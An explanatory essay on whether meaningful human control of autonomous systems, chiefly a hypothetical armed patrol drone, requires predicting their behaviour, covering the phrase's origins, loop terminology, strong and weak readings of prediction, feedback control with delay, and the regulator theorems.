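# Does meaningful human control of autonomous systems require predicting their behaviour?

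## What human control and prediction mean

Meaningful human control is the demand that people stay effectively in charge of what autonomous systems do, and know enough about them to answer for the results. An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person choosing each one. Campaigners first applied the demand to weapons, and writers on driverless vehicles, medicine and artificial intelligence have since taken it up. It raises the question of whether people can control such a machine without being able to predict what it will do and, if they can't, how precise the predictions must be and how far ahead they must reach.

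Suppose an army officer sends an armed patrol drone over a square of countryside, 10 km on each side, for two hours. The drone carries two missiles. It searches for armoured vehicles of one type and may attack any that its software recognises. It can fly 144 km in that time, and its camera covers a strip 500 m wide, so it can inspect at most 72 of the 100 square kilometres. It therefore picks its route as it goes, according to what it sees. A supervisor watches from a distant base over a radio link that hills or jamming may cut. A supervisor is a person who oversees a running system and may be able to stop or redirect it. The officer is the deployer, the person who decides to use the system in this place, at this time and for this purpose. What must she know before launch to be in control of the drone?

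She cannot know which vehicle the weapon will strike, if any. This is ordinarily true for people who use such weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflict zones, though there has been no widespread rollout.

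### Where the phrase came from

Human Rights Watch (2012) reported that some military and robotics experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. It argued that such weapons would be inconsistent with international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought. The following year, Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in an appeal to the UK government. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 called for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control.

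Wood (2026), in a defence of weapons that run without live supervision, complains that Moyes and his organisation gave only a passing idea of what "meaningful human control" required, and that five years later designers and policy-makers still had no detailed theory of it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, traced the demand to two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force with no human control whatsoever is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without any clear awareness of the situation, does not control the attack in a substantive sense. Their proposed key elements include "predictable, reliable and transparent technology". Predictability was therefore an early element of the concept, but as a property of the technology, and that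 item does not specify who has to do the predicting.

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. In the case of the drone, good maintenance and a working recall command might give someone control over the system, but control over each attack requires some connection between a human decision and the particular vehicle that the missile hits.

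Wood traces the later use of "meaningful human control" in medicine, driverless vehicles and AI in general. Meanwhile, the UN talks where the phrase first mattered have changed their wording. The Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, began using "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older phrase too politicised, and regards the new one as a different label for the same idea. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

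### In, on and off the loop

Much of the debate uses three military terms, which Wood defines by what a human can do while the system runs. An in-the-loop system has a person directly involved in its decisions. An on-the-loop system carries out its mission without human input, but a person can override it throughout. An off-the-loop system cannot be guided or overridden by anyone after deployment.

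If the drone had to send a picture and wait for consent before each attack, its supervisor would be in the loop. As described, the supervisor is on the loop while the radio works and off the loop whenever the link fails, which may happen several times in one patrol. While the link is down, the drone follows a rule that its designers wrote long before. Depending on the rule, it may fly home, keep searching but hold its fire, or carry on as normal. The officer can learn that rule before launch, and it is hard to see how she could claim control without knowing it.

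Some governments include the absence of human oversight in their definition of an autonomous weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. The 2017 Dutch definition covers weapons that people deploy knowing that no human can stop the attack after launch. France's requires a total absence of supervision. Under either definition, the patrol drone would not count as an autonomous weapon while its radio works, but it might if a hill blocked the signal.

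The three terms describe a person's position but not what the person knows. Roff and Moyes's button-presser is in the loop, and so is a supervisor who approves a blurred thumbnail every few seconds. Wood makes the same point about operators who don't understand the machine and its surroundings. He also warns that if meaningful control always requires live human supervision, demanding such control amounts to banning off-the-loop systems.

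### What there is to predict

A few definitions of autonomy already settle whether control requires prediction. NATO, as Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, calls a system automated if it follows set rules to "a predictable outcome", and autonomous if it follows an optimal but "potentially unpredictable" course. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, similarly says that autonomous systems are outside human control to the extent that they respond unpredictably. If autonomy means unpredictability and control means predictability, then by definition no one can fully control an autonomous system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, instead defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and attack targets without human intervention, which leaves open whether controlling it requires predicting its behaviour. The answer then depends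 on what "predicting its behaviour" means, that is, on who predicts what, how precisely, and how far ahead.

A forecast can cover the drone's own actions, its environment, or the combined effect of the two. The drone's actions include turning north, classifying a shape as an armoured vehicle, and firing. The environment changes independently of the drone, as when fog comes down or a family shelters from the rain beside a parked armoured vehicle. The combined effect is whom and what the explosion hits. The drone can do exactly what its designers expected, attack a vehicle of the right type, and kill the family, whose presence could not have been predicted from the drone's actions. AP reports that the ICRC contrasts "unpredictable" autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable trajectory. This contrast is fair as a statement about the weapon's action but weaker as a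 statement about effects, since a rifleman also has to guess who will step into the line of fire, although he has to guess only a second or so ahead, while the officer using the drone has to guess two hours ahead.

Forecasts also differ in resolution. A point prediction names the particular action: at twenty past two the drone will attack the vehicle at the ford. The officer cannot make one, because which vehicles the drone meets depends on a route that it has yet to choose. A statistical prediction gives a frequency over many uses. Say that tests show the software taking two civilian lorries in a thousand for armoured vehicles, and that each patrol meets 40 lorries. A hundred patrols will then produce about 100 × 40 × 0.002 = 8 mistaken identifications. If the errors fall independently of one another, the chance of at least one on a given patrol is

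1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or roughly one patrol in thirteen. The officer can do something with that figure, such as refusing to launch over a busy road. She cannot learn from it whether today's patrol is one of the bad ones, and it holds only if the lorries, the light and the weather resemble those of the tests.

A bound is a forecast that behaviour or effects will stay within a stated range, without specifying where in that range. For example, the drone will not leave its square, fire after the two hours are up, or fire more than two missiles. Some bounds are more reliable than others. The missile limit is certain because the drone carries only two. The limit on where the drone flies is only as reliable as its information about its own position, and if that comes from satellite navigation, an enemy can jam the signal.

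A forecast becomes less precise as its horizon, the length of time it covers, increases. One second ahead, the drone's speed and heading fix its position to within a few metres. In five minutes it can fly 6 km in any direction, so from the centre of the square it can reach about 95 of the 100 square kilometres. Two hours ahead, we can predict only that it will be somewhere within its bounds. Knowledge of the surroundings also goes out of date, since a road that was empty at launch may hold a market crowd an hour later. While the radio link works, the supervisor needs to forecast only far enough ahead to notice that something is wrong, decide, and get a stop command through. The officer's forecast, made before launch, has to cover the whole patrol. If the radio fails for good after ten minutes and the drone carries on, her forecast has to cover the remaining 110 minutes.

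The knowledge needed to predict a system's behaviour may be divided among several people. The designers know how the software responded to thousands of test images, but they have never seen this valley. The officer, who has never seen the code, knows the valley and its market days. The supervisor can see the drone's current view when there is a radio link. Suppose the software tends to mistake a lorry with a long pole on its roof for an armoured vehicle, and farmers in the valley carry poles to market that way every Thursday. Nobody will foresee the Thursday strike unless the designers tell the officer about the error or the officer tells them about the poles.

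### Reliability, determinism and understandability

Lists of what control requires tend to group predictability with related properties, as Roff and Moyes did. In 2019, the UN expert group listed predictability, explainability and reliability as separate characteristics that an autonomous weapon might have, though its final report of 2026 uses none of the three words. The three deserve separate treatment because a system can have any one of them and lack another.

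Reliability means consistently performing the intended function under stated conditions. A drone whose camera fails whenever the temperature drops below −20 °C is unreliable in a hard winter but predictable, and an officer who knows about the fault will not use it in such cold. A strong chess program is reliable but less predictable. Its owner can predict that it will beat him, but he cannot predict its moves, since if he could he would play as well as it does.

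A system is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same outputs. Whether someone can predict those outputs also depends on what that person knows. Suppose a drone's designers use a pseudo-random number generator to choose its search pattern, so that the enemy cannot learn its habits. The generator is a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed. Anyone who has the program and the seed can work out the whole pattern in advance, but to a supervisor without the seed, the drone's movements look random. Even a well-informed forecaster cannot predict some deterministic systems, such as the weather, far ahead, because tiny errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially with time. Processes that involve chance can still be predictable in some respects. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it can estimate closely what the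 wheel will earn in a year.

A system is understandable if people can grasp why it does what it does. Anyone can understand a land mine, because weight on the plate sets off the charge, but nobody can predict who will step on it or when. If the drone's image software is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, even its designers may be unable to explain why it mistook one particular lorry for an armoured vehicle, but they can still measure how often it makes that mistake in conditions like those of the tests. Making a system easier to understand helps people predict what it will do only when the missing knowledge is about the system itself, and for the land mine it is about the passers-by.

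An example from Wood illustrates several of these differences. A thermostat learns from sensors how warm the owner of an office feels, and adjusts the heating in ways he cannot readily follow so that the room always feels to him like the 72 °F he asked for. He may not know whether the heater will be running at eleven o'clock, but he can count on being comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which puts a visiting colleague with a medical condition at risk of falling ill. Wood maintains that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and was at fault for not thinking of his visitor. Someone who ties control more closely to foresight could reply that the owner controlled only his own comfort.

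### Four answers

Writers on control disagree in much the same way about what the officer has to know. The most demanding view is that control requires prediction, so the drone is outside her control to the extent that she cannot foresee what it will do. Others think feedback can replace prediction, since a person who can see what the drone is doing and correct it in time does not need to have predicted it. Wood holds that limits set in advance are enough, so an officer who has carefully chosen the place, the time and the kind of target controls the drone even when nobody is watching it. Finally, some philosophers hold that the drone's behaviour must change as the relevant human reasons change, and that someone involved in designing or using the drone must understand it and their own responsibility for it.

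## The view that control requires prediction

The case for this view starts from what it is to choose something. It runs in four steps:

1. To control a system is to bring about, by means of it, an outcome that one has chosen.
2. To choose an outcome is to act in the expectation that it will follow, rather than some other outcome.
3. Someone who cannot say what a system will do has no such expectation when she releases it.
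4. So she does not control the system by releasing it.

The opening claim resembles a definition of control that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in 1984. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a short guide on military ethics, starts from Dennett's definition, on which A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants it to be in. Following a 2022 book by Deane Baker, the guide adds that A must know how to do this. A burglar at a combination safe is able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but he doesn't control whether the safe opens, because he doesn't know the numbers. An officer who can launch the patrol drone at any hour and over any valley, but has no idea what will follow, lacks control for the same reason.

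Prediction is not sufficient for control, since astronomers can predict eclipses to the second without having any control over them. The argument leaves open whether the officer or a supervisor could gain control after the launch by watching the drone and correcting it. It also does not require certainty. A doctor who prescribes a drug that cures four patients in five chooses to treat the infection and expects to succeed, although she may fail.

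### How precise the prediction must be

There is a strong and a weak reading of "say what a system will do". On the strong reading, the officer must predict each of the drone's actions, including which vehicle it will attack. On the weak reading, she must predict the range of effects, and roughly how likely they are, well enough to decide whether to launch. Suppose she can launch at dawn or at noon and has good grounds for these estimates:

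| Launch | Destroys an armoured vehicle and harms no civilian | Returns without firing | Harms a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Noon | 75% | 15% | 10% |

If she picks dawn, she accepts fewer successes in return for less danger to civilians. She is choosing between outcomes, even though she can't name the vehicle. Without at least rough estimates, she would only be choosing a time of day.

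The argument from choice supports only the weak reading, because a person has to foresee an outcome only in the terms in which she chose it. If the officer chose to destroy armoured vehicles in this square without harming anyone else, she must have reason to expect that result. The strong reading needs the further premise that a human must choose each target. That premise may well be right, but it is a claim about which decisions people should keep for themselves, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of control.

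Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, comes close to requiring prediction. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion piece for Communications of the ACM, he insists that military personnel authorise each killing in real time rather than in advance. A person who authorises a strike this way knows the target before the missile leaves, which amounts to predicting a specific outcome seconds ahead. Wallach bases this requirement on the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, though he would allow exceptions, for instance for defences that shoot down incoming missiles.

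The strong reading has few other defenders. Even Heyns treats the loss of control as a matter of degree. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) openly takes the weak view, stating that in many situations it is neither necessary nor practical to anticipate everything a system does. It also notes that forecasts can range in scale from a single user's query to one system, up to the capabilities and safety of the whole field several years ahead. The political philosopher Leveringhaus, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, finds that some of the best-known ethical arguments against autonomous weapons fail to distinguish them from older weapons. He concludes that autonomous weapons are "currently problematic" because they lack predictability. "Currently" suggests that he thinks engineers might fix this. They could hardly do so on the strong reading,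 since no improvement to the drone would let the officer predict where the enemy will drive.

### Prediction attack by attack

Roff and Moyes hold the weak reading. They ask that a technology be predictable "within certain understood parameters", reliable and transparent. Reliability means, among other things, that it degrades gracefully when it breaks, and transparency means that an operator can find out the goals and reasoning behind its actions. They don't think these properties are enough for control. How predictable the outcome is also depends on where people use the technology, so the user needs accurate information about the result she wants, the machine and the context. In an attack, as they describe it, the commander weighs what she expects from a weapon in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results, and some risk is acceptable.

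Roff and Moyes also say that her forecast becomes less reliable when the weapon is less predictable, reliable or transparent, the environment is more complex, the area is wider or the time is longer. The officer's patrol covers 100 square kilometres over two hours, so it is harder to forecast than a ten-minute search of one square kilometre. They also want the user to start the process while her information about the context is still relevant.

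Roff and Moyes are stricter than other holders of the weak reading about the unit to which the forecast applies. They want human judgment over every attack, and would not let a weapon move from one attack to the next without a new order. But they concede that nobody has settled in practical terms how far apart in distance or time the parts of one attack may be. If the drone destroys a vehicle at the ford and, an hour later, another one 8 km away, it is unclear whether it has carried out one attack or two. They fear that armies will stretch the word "attack" to cover whole patrols and then whole campaigns, until the commander's ability to predict outcomes is "either nonexistent or minimal". Without some limit on what counts as one attack, an officer could meet the demand for prediction by describing her plans more vaguely.

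### Where a commander's forecast comes from

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), by Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, looks for what the many proposals about human control have in common. Kwik collected statements that states, international bodies, campaigners and scholars made between 2013 and 2021 about what control requires. He gave them equal weight and identified five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. This is good evidence that people who write about control usually want prediction, although it can't show that they are right to. Kwik remarks that they seldom explain how predictability is linked to control. The argument from choice is one way to explain the link.

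Kwik's own account of the link is causal. The deployer begins with awareness, which has a technical side (what the weapon can do and how it fails), a contextual side (what is in the area) and a third side, how the two interact. An artillery officer lacks the third if he knows his mortar and the weather but not how wind affects a shell, or if he hasn't considered how the enemy might jam or deceive the weapon. To illustrate a technical failure, Kwik retells a famous story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but was actually distinguishing sunny skies from cloudy ones. A commander who knew only its accuracy in tests would have been confident in a worthless forecast of its behaviour.

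The deployer next decides whether to use the weapon at all, a step soldiers call weaponeering. If she uses it, she can then exercise context control by limiting the types of target, the area and the time, or by preventing the software from learning in the field. Such learning might improve the weapon's performance but makes it less predictable. She may also keep a live link to the weapon, though Kwik's sources disagree about whether control requires one.

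Prediction results from awareness and context control. Kwik calls it a "goal-element", meaning one that the other elements serve, following Amanda Musco Eklund, whose similar survey came earlier. He expects a commander who understands the technology and its surroundings to be able to assess the likely outcomes, including the danger to civilians, but he sets no numerical threshold for the forecast. Predictability in his sense is therefore what a particular commander can foresee on a particular occasion, and it may differ between two officers with the same drone.

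Kwik thinks that a commander can make up for poor awareness with tighter limits. Say there is a 2% chance in any ten minutes that civilians wander into the danger area unnoticed, and that these chances are independent. Over the whole two-hour patrol the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22,

and over half an hour it is 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06. By cutting the patrol short, the officer gets a safer forecast without learning anything more about the software.

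Weaponeering doesn't improve the forecast in this scheme, but it matters when the forecast is bad. Kwik quotes two Dutch writers, van den Boogaard and Roorda, who hold that full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may fully compensate for not understanding its possible effects. This can't be true of an officer who launches a drone she doesn't understand, because she still can't foresee what it will do, however free her decision. The claim makes better sense if she decides not to use the drone, since she then keeps control by choosing an outcome she can predict, which is that the drone will do nothing.

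The last element, accountability, generally requires a state of mind and a causal link. Awareness and prediction supply the state of mind, because an officer who knew the weapon and could foresee the result cannot plead ignorance. The decisions to launch and to set certain limits supply the causal link. Kwik offers this in response to the worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. His response covers only what the officer could foresee. If she was as careful as anyone could expect and the drone still did something nobody had foreseen, her decision caused the harm but the state of mind is missing. A reviewer who otherwise admired Kwik's article suggested that he might be underestimating the "black box" aspect of artificial intelligence. Kwik's reply, which he had argued earlier with Tom van Engers, is that a deployer cannot lawfully use a system so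 opaque that she lacks technical awareness of it.

### When foresight runs out

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, written for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability together with understandability. In his account, AI "should do what we expect it to do", and for reasons that people can grasp. He asks what level of each is appropriate in a given use of a weapon, which presupposes that the answer varies between uses. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, which draws on his work, observes that systems often behave predictably in simulated operations but surprise their users in the field, where they meet unexpected inputs, deception and changing conditions.

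According to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a notice on a website about AI regulation, the study recommends that governments and researchers agree on a common vocabulary, learn from civilian efforts, study what determines the appropriate levels of predictability and understandability, develop standard metrics for both, and find out whether training and testing can prepare people for AI that remains unpredictable. Holland Michel would hardly have asked for metrics if adequate ones had existed in 2020, so an officer then had no agreed scale for judging whether her drone was predictable enough.

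Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, are more pessimistic about what foresight can achieve. They define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can answer "what will an AI system do?", and the "predictability problem" as the risks that arise when one can't. The answer has to be available at deployment. It is not enough for engineers to show afterwards that the outcome followed logically from how the system works.

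They trace the problem to two sources. First, designing, developing and deploying an AI system takes so many steps that nobody can account for every error or emergent behaviour that might result. Second, even a system with no detectable errors may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, better recognition software would not stop the drone from striking an armoured vehicle that its crew abandoned last week and villagers are now stripping for scrap, because the drone has identified the vehicle correctly.

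If Taddeo and colleagues are right, then on the strong reading nobody controls any AI system they deploy. They don't draw that conclusion, and propose ways to manage the risk. Their eight recommendations centre on teams of humans and machines, and include shared standards for the make-up of these teams, certification schemes that assess how predictable a system is, and audits. They want agencies to include unpredictability, and its possible effects on human rights and democratic values, in the cost-benefit analysis before deciding to use a system. They also adapt the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practical", with a lower tolerance for risk where decisions have a greater impact. They say this framework would not be enough on its own to identify and reduce the risks.

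### Predictability between partners

Engineers who design machines to work alongside people make a more practical version of this demand. They want each partner in a team to be observable, predictable and directable. A partner is observable if the others can see its condition and what it is trying to do, predictable if they can rely on what it will do next when they plan their own actions, and directable if they can change what it does. These requirements apply to the people as well as the machines, since a drone that shares airspace with a helicopter also needs some estimate of where the pilot is going.

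Here the partners' tasks determine how much they need to predict. Infantry walking under the patrol drone must be sure that it won't fire at anything within, say, 500 m of them, but they don't need to know whether it will turn north or south at the end of the valley. The supervisor needs to know whether it will hold its fire when the radio link fails, and the ground crew needs to know when it will land. None of them has to understand the image software, because people can learn a partner's habits by working with it, much as a rider learns a horse's.

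Wallach gives the example of a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, that veered off the runway after landing successfully on 6 December 1999. Its nose collapsed in the desert, and the damage came to $5.3 million. Wallach attributes the accident to operators misunderstanding what the aircraft was doing. After such failures, he writes, people tend to blame the humans and propose giving the machine more autonomy, which makes its actions even harder for the people working with it to anticipate. He also cites work by Heather Roff and David Danks, who concluded that it will take a great deal of time, training and money before soldiers trust weapons that plan or learn.

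A machine can make up for a lack of predictability by being observable. If the drone displays its next turn and intended target a minute in advance, the supervisor has to forecast only what will happen after that minute, provided the link is working.

### Nothing is perfectly predictable

One objection to this view is that it requires something impossible. When government experts met in Geneva in April 2016, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2016), listed predictability and autonomy among the concepts they were to refine in working towards a working definition of autonomous weapons. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told the meeting that only laws of physics are absolutely predictable. Everything else is predictable to some degree, which one could in theory express as a probability. We say that people control rifles and cars, even though a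 rifle can jam and a car's brakes can fail.

The objection refutes the demand for certainty. Those who hold the weak reading can accept it, since they ask only for estimates, but they must then say how good the estimates need to be. Wallach approaches this question through risk, which he treats as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. If two weapons each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, and a mistake by one kills 3 people while a mistake by the other kills 30,000, the expected deaths per use are 0.003 and 30. An officer might reasonably accept the first weapon and refuse the second, although they are equally predictable. Wallach wants states to prohibit autonomous launches of nuclear weapons, and calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming, because nobody can keep retesting them. For other weapons, he expects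 states to differ over how much unpredictability they will accept, though he favours a broad ban. Roff and Moyes likewise ask for "sufficient" predictability and regard the choice of threshold as political.

Wallach defines a weapon as predictable if, within the limits of the task its makers designed it for, it behaves as anticipated and yields the intended result. This definition conflates what people expect with what they want. The drone whose camera fails in the cold behaves as a well-informed officer anticipates without yielding the intended result.

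Treating this as a matter of degree also raises the question of whether a very good forecast is enough for control. Suppose an army has records good enough to predict that 40 of the 1,000 mines it is about to lay, give or take five, will kill a civilian. It can reduce that number by laying fewer mines, but it would be odd to say that it controls whom the mines kill. Someone who thinks the army should control this will, like Roff and Moyes, want people to be able to predict each attack, and a more accurate forecast of the total will not satisfy them.

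### Soldiers and dogs

Another objection is that military commanders control soldiers, and handlers control dogs, without foreseeing everything they will do, and that if this counts as control, there is no reason to require more foresight for machines.

An officer who sends a patrol to hold a bridge can't predict each shot, but she knows roughly what trained soldiers do in that situation. If she had no idea whether they would hold the bridge or go home, we would not say that she controlled them. The rules on command responsibility fit this. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5* explains that an officer is typically liable for a subordinate's war crime if the available information gave warning of it and the officer failed to take reasonable steps. The officer doesn't have to have foreseen the particular act. The comparison with human command therefore counts against the strong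 reading, that control requires predicting each act, but not against the weak reading, that it requires knowing roughly what the system will do.

A commander can also apply what she knows about one soldier or gun to others, but she may not be able to do this with machines that learn. The Future of Life Institute notes that a soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, whereas autonomous weapons that learn will not be so easily interchangeable. Two drones that were identical when they left the factory may have learned different things within a month, so an officer who knows one well could be wrong about the other.

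Soldiers also differ from machines in that they can understand an order, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial for what they do. When something happens that the commander did not foresee, a soldier can use his own judgment. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn has argued that an autonomous weapon should be subordinate to responsible command, as a soldier is. Roff and Moyes object that he doesn't show how to achieve this with a system that is neither a moral nor a legal agent.

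That reply doesn't work for animals, which can't stand trial either. Roff and Moyes report Roff's suggestion that, in the near term, advanced autonomous weapons might be like the marine mammals that navies use to detect divers and locate mines. The people in charge would then be responsible for failing to train and look after them properly. The analogy helps to explain responsibility, but these animals are used for searching and watching. A sea lion that swims to the wrong object wastes time, while the drone's mistakes can kill people, so by Wallach's reasoning the officer would need to predict the drone's behaviour much more accurately than the sea lion's.

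We also judge whether animals are under control partly by what we can expect of them. Under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a dog is dangerously out of control when there are grounds for reasonable apprehension that it will injure someone, whether or not it does. A handler can't say which way a trained dog will run when let off the lead, but he should keep it on the lead unless he can say that it won't bite a child.

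## The view that feedback and intervention can replace prediction

The argument from choice leaves open whether someone could gain control after the launch. Control engineers steer running machines by feedback, which means measuring a machine's present state and correcting any error. A household thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold, without a weather forecast or any information about who will open a window. If a person can supervise an autonomous system in the same way, she may be able to steer it even when she cannot predict its behaviour.

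### Steering without a forecast

Suppose the patrol drone is unstable in the air, so that a small tilt grows unless something corrects it. Divide time into steps of a tenth of a second, and let x(t) be the tilt in degrees at step t. One step later the tilt is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

Here a is the factor by which the tilt grows on its own, u(t) is the autopilot's correction, and d(t) is a disturbance, an outside influence the controller did not choose. The disturbances here are gusts of wind that nobody can forecast, but none tilts the drone by more than D degrees in one step. If a = 1.2, an uncorrected tilt of 1 degree grows to more than 6 degrees within a second.

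The simplest autopilot pushes back in proportion to the tilt, so that u(t) = −k·x(t) for some fixed number k. Substituting this into the equation gives

x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) + d(t)

If |a − k| is below 1, each step shrinks what remains of the earlier tilt, so in the long run the tilt stays within D/(1 − |a − k|) degrees. If a and k are both 1.2 and D is 1, the drone stays within 1 degree of level, although the rule contains no forecast of the gusts.

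The designer also needs only a rough estimate of a to stop the tilt from growing for ever. With k = 1.2, the tilt stays bounded for any true a between 0.2 and 2.2. A poor estimate does make the flight rougher. If a is really 1.7, the limit on the tilt is 2 degrees instead of 1, and if it is 2.1, the limit is 10 degrees.

She still has to predict that a lies in that range and that no gust exceeds D. Because these predictions only set bounds, she can promise that the drone will stay within 1 degree of level, but not say which way it will lean at noon. If a storm brings gusts ten times as strong, the limit widens to 10 degrees and the promise fails. Feedback therefore still requires prediction, but she only has to forecast how strong gusts can be, which is much easier than forecasting each gust.

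### What delay does

Suppose the autopilot fails and the supervisor has to keep the drone level by remote control, using measurements that reach her τ steps late. The drone's tilt will have changed by the time she reacts to it. If she corrects by k = 1.2 times the measured tilt, a delay of one step makes the drone rock from side to side, with swings that grow by about 10% per step. A smaller k fixes this, but no value of k works when the delay is five steps.

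A better controller works out what the tilt must be by now. It starts from the last measurement, applies the model, and adds the effects of the corrections it has already sent. Suppose its model is perfect. It can then cancel everything except the gusts that struck after the last measurement, whose combined effect on the next tilt is

d(t) + a·d(t−1) + … + a^τ·d(t−τ)

In the worst case these gusts all add up, and the error is

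D(1 + |a| + … + |a|^τ)

No controller can guarantee less, since the measurements would be the same if each of those gusts had blown the other way. With D = 1, the worst-case errors in degrees are:

| Growth factor a | No delay | τ = 5 (half a second) | τ = 10 (one second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 9.9 | 32 |

Delay does little harm when a = 0.5, because the tilt dies away on its own. When a = 1.2, the tilt from each gust grows while the supervisor waits to hear about it. A pencil is harder to balance on one palm than a broom because a shorter stick falls faster. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) shows that, with a given delay, nobody can balance a very short stick and also cope well with noise.

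Delay therefore makes prediction necessary. *Descending Predictive Feedback* (2021) analyses a controller that has internal predictive signals only because of delay. The controller with the perfect model also predicts in this sense, since it has to calculate the present state from an old measurement. But it can't cancel gusts that haven't yet shown up in its measurements unless it gets advance warning of them. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives an exact formula in which the combined effect of delay and advance warning depends only on the delay minus the warning. At a = 1.2, three steps' warning of every gust would reduce the error from 9.9 degrees to about 3.6, and six steps' warning would reduce it to zero.

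That last figure assumes a radio link of unlimited capacity. If the link carries only R bits per step, the same formula adds a further error, and no controller can keep the process stable unless |a| is less than 2^R. A tilt that tripled at every step would need more than 1.58 bits per step. *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations* (2015) finds that the less certain the model, the higher the data rate and the more reliable the link must be. So a rough model may be enough for an autopilot wired to its sensors but not for a remote supervisor with a slow or unreliable link.

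People show a similar pattern. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, had volunteers use a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. In one experiment they delayed the display, made the steering coarser, or did both. The error with both changes was roughly the sum of the errors from each change alone, as their model (with a = 1) predicts, though they averaged over only four people. In another experiment a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. The error from bumps and bends together was again close to the sum of the errors from each, which suggests that people handle them separately. A fast, crude reflex deals with bumps that people can't see coming, and slower, more accurate planning deals with the bends they can see ahead.

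Designers can divide the work on the drone in the same way. The autopilot corrects the tilt within a tenth of a second, and the supervisor watches for slower problems, such as a drift towards a village. The drone flies at 20 metres per second. If the signal delay, her reaction time and the return of her command take five seconds in all, she has to predict roughly what the drone will do over the next 100 metres.

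### What the regulator theorems prove

Three well-known results about regulators, devices that hold something steady against disturbances, can look like proofs that control always requires prediction. One is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published in 1956. Suppose a regulator faces 12 disturbances and has 3 responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator must then use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, so there are at least 4 different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

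This law limits what a regulator with too few responses can achieve. The regulator must detect which disturbance it faces in time to respond, but it doesn't have to predict which one will come. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the law with a heating system that is too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The paper distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, since a powerful heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weak one.

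A supervisor who can intervene only with a recall button has two responses, to press it or not, while the drone may face thousands of disturbances. The law does not rule out her controlling the drone, because it assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, and the recall button is an exception. Pressing it sends the drone home whether the drone has met fog, a wedding party or a software fault, so she needs a reason to press it but not a separate plan for every event.

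Roger Conant and Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem in 1970, in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes vary less. They proved that, among the regulators that minimise this entropy, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. A thermostat that heats whenever the room is cold is a "model" of the room in this sense, because its state depends on the room's state, but it makes no forecast. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and deterministic mappings. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) observes that agents with memory and only a partial view of their surroundings don't meet these conditions, which therefore exclude supervisors.

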